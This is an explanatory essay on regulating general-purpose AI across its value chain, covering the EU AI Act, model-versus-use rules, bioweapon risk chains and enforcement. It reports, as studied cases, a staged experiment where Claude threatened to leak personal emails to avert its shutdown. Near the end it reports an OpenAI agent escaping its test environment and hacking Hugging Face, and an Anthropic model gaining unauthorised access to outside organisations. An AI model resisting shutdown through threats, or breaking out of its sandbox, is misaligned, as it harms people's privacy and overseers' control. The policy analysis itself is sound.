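# Governing general-purpose AI models when the risk depends on what users do with them

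## How later users come to set the risk of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that builds such a model, its provider, first trains it on very large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The result is a set of numbers called the model's weights. The same weights can produce a school quiz or a tenancy agreement, depending on what the user asks for.

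General-purpose AI models are hard to govern because their providers make only some of the decisions that harm depends on. Other companies and private individuals make the rest later, often without the provider knowing. By contrast, the maker of a lawnmower determines most of what can go wrong with it by deciding what it is for.

### A model and the system around it

A model's weights are of no use to anyone until somebody adds a way to type in requests and read the answers, and usually much more. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, a model needs such components before it counts as an "AI system", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to the law. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, are part of the ChatGPT system, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and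 web access.

The difference carries legal weight. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the Parliament, which had to agree the text, added a chapter on general-purpose models. As the Parliament's researchers put it in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the law now regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities. (Whether lawmakers should aim at models or at uses is a dispute of its own.)

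### Who decides what along the chain

Several companies may stand between the provider and the person who feels the result. The whole sequence is the value chain. Roughly in the AI Act's vocabulary, the roles are these:

| Actor | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, trained refusals, terms of access | Test results and known failures of the model; requests, if it runs the model on its own servers |
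| Modifier | The data for any further training | How the altered model does on the modifier's own task |
| System provider | Standing instructions, connected tools, filters, interface | How the product does in its own tests |
| Deployer, such as an employer or hospital | Where the system runs, on whom, and who checks the output | The people and decisions involved |
| End user | The request, and what happens to the answer | Their own purpose |
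| Affected person | Usually nothing | The outcome, and sometimes that AI had a part in it |

Sources use different terms for these roles. US laws usually use the term "developer" for the provider. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model, whereas the AI Act applies it to the organisation that uses the finished product.

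One company can also hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. As ChatGPT's deployer, OpenAI designs the interface and can study how people use it. But when a software firm buys access to the same model and sells a product built on it, OpenAI cannot see most of the context around each request.

### One model, three uses

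Suppose a provider releases one model and three parties take it up in the same month, all with identical weights.

A small company sells an app in which a cartoon owl tells bedtime stories generated by a general-purpose model. The model has no particular audience until the company designs the app for six-year-olds. That choice creates the hazard, because a ghost story that amuses an adult can keep a child awake. The company also decides whether to filter the stories and whether the owl remembers the child from one night to the next. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that public-facing firms like this one depend on model providers behind the scenes but heavily influence how people understand and use a model.

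The second party builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software and compliance staff at a bank to set out a design for one, using a bought-in model with no further training. The tool works in five stages:

1. It extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions.
2. It turns that information into vectors, lists of numbers that stand for meaning.
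3. It scores each applicant, either by measuring how close the applicant's vector lies to the job's or by asking the language model for a recommendation.
4. It sorts the scores into a shortlist.
5. A recruiter makes the final decision.

The obvious hazard is unfair exclusion, and decisions by several people contribute to it. The tool's developers decide which features of a CV count as signs of a good employee, perhaps in the wording of a prompt, months before anyone applies. The employer later decides which vacancies to use the tool for, and a recruiter then decides how far down the list to read.

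The third party is a person who opens a general chat assistant and asks for help with making a weapon. No system provider designed a product for this and no employer approved it. The user creates the hazard when they ask, but they can get only what the model is able to give, and the model's provider had already chosen the training data and how hard to train the model to refuse. The provider could also have foreseen the request. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which is voluntary guidance for providers, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the misuses to identify.

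### What a later choice can change

The instruction is the easiest thing for a user to change. A chatbot answers one question at a time and leaves the user to act on the answer, while an AI agent takes a goal and carries out the steps itself. Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which stays with the person, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. For example, someone who tells an agent to cut a company's costs has chosen the aim but not the means, and may object to how the agent does it.

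The risk of a general-purpose model depends partly on the tools and data that somebody connects to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated firm, gave it access to internal emails and told it to advance a broad goal. The emails showed that management planned to shut Claude down. Claude threatened to reveal personal information, also from the emails, unless management cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was staged, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real firms. But access to the emails supplied both the motive for the threat and the material for it, and in a real firm the system provider or the deployer would decide whether to connect a mailbox.

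Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. The provider and a downstream firm often do this together. The provider supplies the base model and the computing power, and the downstream firm supplies its own data and knowledge of the field, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). So a provider can host the whole operation without having chosen the examples that changed the model's behaviour.

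The same system can perform differently when it moves to a new place with new users. Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This compares only two offices, and nobody controlled who talked to the machine or how hard they tried to fool it. But a provider is in roughly the same position when a product that performs well in-house goes out to customers.

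The last choice is how far to rely on the output. Formally, the recruiter using the hiring tool always makes the decision, but Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in that position will rubber-stamp the software's suggestions. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 400 applications, the other 380 are rejected on the ranking alone. Another office could use the same software and have someone read every application.

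### Misuse, carelessness and honest error

Similar bad outcomes can have quite different causes. For example, the hiring tool might keep rejecting older applicants for any of several reasons.

The employer may have wanted that result and written the instruction to get it, which would be deliberate misuse. A person who wants the harm will ignore warnings and user manuals, so any safeguard has to work without their cooperation. A model that keeps refusing under pressure might stop them, as might closing their account. The courts can deal with them after the fact.

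Risk can also come from careless deployment. An employer that wants a fair hiring process might buy a tool that its maker tested on graduate applications, then use it on mid-career ones without checking the results. The employer is at fault, but regulators can find it and it has a reason to avoid fines, so it would probably have run the checks if a law had required them.

Another employer did check the tool, and it passed, but the model's provider then released an update that shifted the scores. Punzi and colleagues list such updates, which the system provider can't control, among the risks that a hiring tool's makers need to plan for. Fining the employer for this honest error would achieve little. Notice of the update would have helped, and so would a log showing that the ranking had changed.

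An expert report backed by more than 30 countries and organisations sorts the risks differently, into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and reserves misuse for intentional harm or crime, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*. That scheme has no separate category for careless deployment. It should have one, because companies further up the chain have an interest in blaming customers for every failure. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the US, where software suppliers pushed risk management onto end users, who often lacked the practical means to do it.

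### A product without a purpose

Product safety law starts from what a product is for. A ladder is for climbing, so its manufacturer makes sure it bears a climber's weight. A careful manufacturer also considers people who stand on the top step even though the label forbids it.

EU lawmakers carried both ideas into the AI Act. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a system's intended purpose as the use and setting its provider intends, judged by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose strongly affects which duties apply. A system whose purpose includes recruitment, for example, generally counts as "high-risk" and falls under the Act's heaviest duties, which apply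 to such uses from December 2027.

The concept of intended purpose fits general-purpose AI badly. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) gives the examples of ChatGPT and Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which have no single aim. This makes misuse hard to identify too, since a use can depart from the intended purpose only if there is one. Both terms are also defined for systems, and neither definition covers a model on its own. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) adds that the definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't specify whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention counts. That criticism seems a little unfair, because the neighbouring definition of intended purpose names the provider. But a supply chain can include a model provider and one or more system providers, and they may describe the purpose differently.

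The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising suggested otherwise. This makes it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk rules by leaving a system's purpose open, but it also blurs the draft's distinction between intended use and foreseeable misuse. The draft gives the foreseeability of a high-risk use as a reason to treat that use as intended. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

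Users further down the chain can still put a model to a use that its provider has clearly excluded. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employee may have changed the system's purpose for that company. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, says these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies could take on those duties without noticing.

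Barrett and colleagues ask the provider of a model to list its reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and "abuses", along with their likely effects, without waiting for anyone to declare a purpose. This works well for a request for a weapon, which any provider can imagine, but less well for a hiring tool, where the danger comes from the details of one prompt and one employer's habits.

### Who knows the model and who knows the use

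Reed and colleagues write that providers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how people will use them. The organisation that deploys a model knows that use best, but may not know about faults that others further up the supply chain have already found. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared. Some of it does not exist yet, because a company can create a risk without realising it, and some risks arise only when separately built parts start to work together. More openness would therefore solve only part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent's provider cannot fully anticipate what the model will do with particular tools in a particular workplace.

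The AI Act requires some disclosure between companies, but Punzi and colleagues show that the hiring tool's maker receives little of it. The model's provider must document its training methods and the reasons for its main design choices, but only the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, and national authorities are entitled to that record. The toolmaker gets a shorter, high-level version, yet it must demonstrate that the finished product meets the high-risk rules.

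Barrett and colleagues suggest that each risk-management task should go to whichever organisation has the information and capability to act on it, or could best acquire them. For trained refusals, that is clearly the provider. For the hiring tool, no organisation fully qualifies. Once the high-risk rules apply, an applicant who misses the shortlist will have a right to an explanation from the employer. The employer can see her score but must ask the toolmaker how to explain it. The toolmaker can supply its prompts, its test results and the provider's short document. The provider has the full record of how it trained the model but no information about the vacancy.

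## Regulating the model, the use, or the steps to harm

Lawmakers who want to prevent these harms must choose what to regulate. They can regulate the model itself, however people later use it, or a particular use, such as hiring, with any software. They can also list the steps that lead to a harm and put rules where they would prevent the most harm. The choice largely determines who bears the burden and whether anyone has to act before the damage or only after it.

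### Rules on uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules on general-purpose models end up broad but shallow. Software for hiring, lending or tenant screening always helps somebody make a decision about a person, so one set of rules on fairness and explanation fits all of it. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it also writes bedtime stories that might frighten children, contracts that might contain invented facts, and computer code that might have security holes. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A rule for every use can therefore refer only to those properties, which don't show whether a particular story will frighten a child.

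The argument rests on four differences between general-purpose AI and task-specific AI, which its makers train to predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay:

1. A general-purpose model has many uses with little in common, so it makes a poor target for a rule.
2. It is hard to test. The maker of a credit-scoring tool can hold back some old loans, run the tool on them and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. Anyone with the same data should get the same result. Tests of general-purpose models measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with questions unlike the ones people really ask, and a new prompt or some fine-tuning can change the score.
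3. It raises legal problems that were rare or minor before, including copyright in its output, defamation and help with weapons. Each has its own body of law and its own experts.
4. Responsibility is harder to divide. The maker of a task-specific tool usually knows what the customer wants it for. With a general-purpose model several companies share the work, and once one of them has fine-tuned it, a court may struggle to separate what each contributed.

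The point about testing is weaker for specific dangers than for general quality, because researchers can check whether a model helps untrained people with one dangerous kind of task even though they can't test everything it might do. They have already done this for biology.

Rules on a technology also give companies a reason to switch to a different one. EU law on genetically modified crops covered those made with recombinant DNA. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky.

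The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in March 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, for example, may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so its provider could only stop it from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, for instance in scanners that check incoming mail.

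Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults too, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person in the picture consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudes, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that tradeoff is worthwhile. This suggests that their objection is to the loss of legitimate uses, since a provider can block a great deal if it is willing to turn away enough innocent requests. Refusing all nudes sacrifices fairly little legitimate use, refusing all emails would ruin the product, and refusing all bioengineering requests falls somewhere in between.

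In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures do belong in the model, while others belong in the system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse has some value, so the two sides differ less than their titles suggest.

If the law puts duties on the company that uses a model, that company needs to be able to inspect the model. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposed that anyone selling a model for hiring, medicine or other high-risk uses be required to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test it freely and take full responsibility for the product. This would largely solve the hiring toolmaker's problem of having to vouch for a model it knows little about. But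 providers that charge for each request have strong commercial reasons to resist. Engler also conceded that the proposal does nothing to prevent malicious use and probably makes it slightly worse, since more copies of the model would circulate.

### Rules on models

Malicious use provides the strongest case for regulating models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued early on that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and that misuse is hard to prevent once the model is in use. They concluded that society has to manage the risks in advance.

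Providers are also easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten US firms that build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Caputo (2025) notes that regulating such companies puts the burden on those best able to bear it rather than on users. If a provider keeps the weights private, nobody else can retrain the model, and every product built on it relies on the provider's training. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety training, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

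Some harms also can't be repaired by a later penalty. An employer that rejected applicants unfairly can compensate them and run the process again, but a fine can't bring back people killed in an engineered pandemic, and a person willing to start one may not fear punishment.

Wang and colleagues accept this argument for a narrow class of cases. They would allow a rule on the technology itself if it meets three conditions:

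- Rules on uses or outcomes can't practically deal with the risk.
- The harm is severe and plausible, and it comes from the technology or the way somebody has configured it.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it does.

The hiring tool fails the first condition because discrimination law can be applied to the employer whatever software it uses. Help with a biological weapon meets it, since a ban on using the weapon would take effect too late. Whether such help meets the second condition depends on how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it, and the third depends on how much legitimate work in biology a rule would obstruct.

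Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the claim, often made by supporters of rules on uses, that such rules are the lighter option. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services, and it defined "decision" very loosely. An employer that posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. Their example is a small business, although by their own description the bill exempted small businesses that merely used AI. A large employer would have faced the same question. The example mostly shows that a badly drafted definition is expensive, but rules on uses reach far more organisations than rules on models, so a drafting error in them costs more.

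Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want the law to centre on models either. Most laws of that kind pick out models by training compute, which they consider a poor guide to danger. They also give examples of risks that no single model contains. A thief might steal a developer's secret training method, or a developer might combine a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows a lot. They would regulate the company instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This fits the argument that providers are few and rich. But a spending threshold would miss a company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and Caputo sees increasing evidence that regulators will no longer be able to predict a model's abilities from the resources behind it.

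### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries who should deal with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, scoring how responsible seven kinds of actor were from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

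Developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high on most. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts rated them and users as the most vulnerable. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Many of the high scores for developers met that standard, particularly for malicious use and system safety.

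This is good evidence of what specialists expect, but it helps less with the choice between regulating models and regulating uses. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of how far an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills, and how much it contributes to the harm. A developer could therefore score 5 because it caused a problem or because only it can fix it, and those reasons would justify different laws. The category for weapons and cyberattacks covered both state weapons programmes and lone individuals with off-the-shelf AI, which are unlikely to need the same rule. The researchers also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data would not resolve. They did not ask whether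 any particular measure would work.

### Following the steps to a harm

Singhal (2026) writes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a gun locked in a safe is secure, but that laws, training and norms around the people who hold guns make a society safe from them. By the same reasoning, a regulator who looks only at a model may overlook barriers elsewhere that prevent more harm.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to find those barriers. A regulator first writes out the "risk chain", the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm, and notes what makes each step difficult. The regulator then checks which existing laws depend on those difficulties. Finally, the regulator asks whether AI removes the difficulties, for example by merging several steps into one, providing a way around a controlled resource, or making the work faster and cheaper.

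Their worked example is a biological weapon. In outline, an attacker has to get through five stages, and different people could intervene at each.

| Stage | What stands in the way | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Few people want to do this, and fewer have a workable plan | Police and intelligence services; a provider that sees the requests |
| Knowledge | Years of scientific training | Model providers; journals that withhold sensitive methods |
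| Materials | Controlled or scarce supplies | Suppliers that screen orders; licensing authorities |
| Laboratory | Equipment, practical skill and time | Laboratory managers; bodies that license researchers |
| Release | Further time, skill and resources | Police; health authorities, which can limit the spread |

Because an attacker must pass every stage, the overall chance of success is the chances at each stage multiplied together. To illustrate with invented figures, a novice with a 50% chance at each of the five stages would have about a 3% chance of completing them all. If AI made two stages certain, that would rise to 12.5%, four times as high. A well-funded team with a 90% chance at each stage would go from 59% to 73%. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical study of such chains, reaches a similar result. When many steps are necessary, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor,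 even though weaker ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

AI lowers the barriers to harm much more at some stages than at others. At the idea stage, it probably does little to make people want to cause mass death, but it can help them plan it. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce new viruses. This use of AI mainly extends what skilled people can do.

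The knowledge barrier has weakened most clearly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice steering them, so more practised users might get more out of them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the information a bioterrorist might want from a chatbot was already on the internet, but the novices in this study were evidently less able to use online information without AI.

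The need for physical materials is a stronger barrier, because a chatbot can't supply them. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that AI might suggest alternatives to controlled materials, which would weaken any rule based on a fixed list.

The best evidence on the laboratory stage comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In a later analysis that pooled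 the tasks, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from somewhat lower to 2.6 times.

The need for hands-on skill only partly explains why AI didn't help novices in the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Nobody has shown that better advice would have changed the trial's result, but a barrier that consists partly of models' mistakes will not last as models improve.

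Automation could lower the skill barrier in another way. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of the breakdowns, so its operators could also check what a customer asks for. The experiments on novices did not cover the release stage.

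The evidence for Wang and colleagues' second condition, that AI could plausibly help an attacker, is strong on knowledge but much weaker on practical work. That seems enough to justify some duties on model providers, given the possible scale of the harm. But a supplier that screens its orders provides protection whichever model the attacker used, including one altered to remove its refusals. Guerra likewise calls for building layered defences before AI's abilities in this area become undeniable.

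The method works well here because biologists and security services already understand the steps. It is less useful for a harm that nobody has thought of, since there are no known steps to map. It also tends to create duties for several agencies that may not normally work together.

### Four tests for placing a duty

A lawmaker still has to decide who should carry the duty at each step in a chain. The arguments above suggest considering control, knowledge, cost and enforcement.

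An organisation has control if it can change the outcome. A provider can retrain its model, a materials supplier can refuse an order, and a recruiter can read further down a ranked list of applicants. Applicants can do none of these things, which is a good reason not to make them responsible for spotting a biased ranking.

An organisation with control may still not know when to use it, as with the provider whose model writes a phishing email. The law can require organisations to pass some knowledge along the chain, which Engler wanted to do by having them pass on the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company that hosts a model can recognise misuse much more easily from the hundreds of requests an account has made than by judging each request as it arrives. They would therefore require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

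The "least cost avoider" principle from the economics of law places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, who may not be the richest company in the chain. OpenAI has more money than a firm that makes email scanners, but scanning emails for malicious links is far cheaper than building a model that refuses to write emails, once the loss to everyone who wanted an innocent email is included. For a hiring tool, the employer can probably compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants more cheaply than a model provider can test the model for every vacancy in every country.

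Finally, a regulator has to be able to enforce the duty. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, where no developer of the most advanced models is based. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Bans targeted what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The focus on uses arises at least partly because these governments can't license or tax most of the developers, so they regulate the organisations they can reach.

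The United States is in a different position because several leading providers are based there. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, three states have passed laws on safety frameworks for advanced AI, and the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria.

The four tests can therefore point to different organisations. Kenya, for example, is drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in Schwab and colleagues' sample. A Kenyan regulator could inspect a local supplier of laboratory materials on its own. But to get an American model changed, it would need the company's cooperation, some power over the company's business in Kenya, or help from the US government.

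## Duties on the company that builds the model

A provider can work out what a person with certain skills and equipment could do with its model, even without knowing who will use it. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge for the heaviest lorry likely to cross it, although the comparison is a little generous because lorry drivers rarely try to destroy the bridge. For the gravest harms, laws on providers require the company to imagine kinds of user, test what each could get out of the model and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The EU has the most detailed rules of this kind.

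### Which companies and models the EU rules cover

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). This applies whether the model is free or paid. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that makes a large enough change to someone else's model can also become a provider.

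The range of tasks a model can do is hard to measure, so the Commission uses training compute as a marker. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The second marker is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as having systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, multiplied together. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would take about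 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the threshold. Its provider can make this estimate before training begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the provider must base its case on what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the model's size, training data and reach, and for reach the Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

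### Duties for all models and for the most capable

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give some information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Because the duties are to describe the model, a provider could meet all of them without considering how somebody might use the model to hurt people.

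That duty is in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. As RGPD's *Article 55* sets out, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, which includes harm that other people cause with the model.

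The duty covers only systemic risks. Under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a risk is systemic only if it comes specifically from high-impact capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain". Help with a biological weapon clearly qualifies, but one employer's unfair shortlist doesn't. The same bias in thousands of employers' shortlists might, since the definition includes effects on fundamental rights, but the provider could reply that much weaker models produce biased shortlists too.

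### How a provider tests for users it has never met

The Act doesn't explain how a company should assess what strangers plan to do with its model, but the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 55(2), a provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. It can also expect more requests for information.

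A signatory first lists the risks its model could pose. The list must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health.

For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios to stand in for the users it can't see. A scenario for a biological weapon would set out who the attacker is, what training and equipment they have, how they reach the model and which steps they need help with. This is close to the risk chain that Wang and colleagues recommend to regulators. One scenario might involve a novice typing into a chat window, and another a trained biologist running an AI agent. The provider has to estimate how far each person could get with the model's help, but not whether either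 is actually a customer.

The company can test how much the model could help someone cause harm by using question sets, simulated tasks, attempts by experts to get round the safeguards, and trials with human novices like the one Hong and colleagues ran. A model that refuses every dangerous question would look harmless even if it could answer them all. Testers therefore need a version with fewer safeguards, and they have to try about as hard as a realistic attacker would. Outside evaluators normally take part, but the company may do without them if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that met the rules, or if the company can't find anyone qualified.

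Test results can't show whether a model's risk is acceptable until somebody decides how much risk is too much. Signatories to the Code have to set acceptance levels in advance, based mostly on what the model can do, and leave a margin in case the tests understate its abilities. As a hypothetical example, a company might refuse to release a model that doubled novices' success rate at some laboratory task, unless safeguards brought the rate back down. The Code lets each company choose its own levels. That's probably unavoidable, because governments haven't agreed on any, but it means two providers could run identical tests on equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

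When a model exceeds the level, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risk again, or withhold the model. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or give access to a few trusted customers first. It must also protect the weights, since a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. The provider explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, normally before release.

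The assessment stays open after that. Signatories must collect feedback from users, reports of flaws and outside research, and think again if any of it undermines their conclusion. (Some also monitor individual accounts for misuse.) If the model is involved in a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
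- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to health or property

These duties depend on someone being able to describe the harm beforehand. EU lawmakers knew this would not always be possible. In the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*), they acknowledged that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

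The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce them. It relied on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which remain its preferred first step, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

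The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and Christoph describes them as a ladder. The AI Office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

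On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He represents providers before the AI Office and had found it very cooperative before the requests.

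Attention soon turned to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considered it a new step to say this in connection with actual incidents. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

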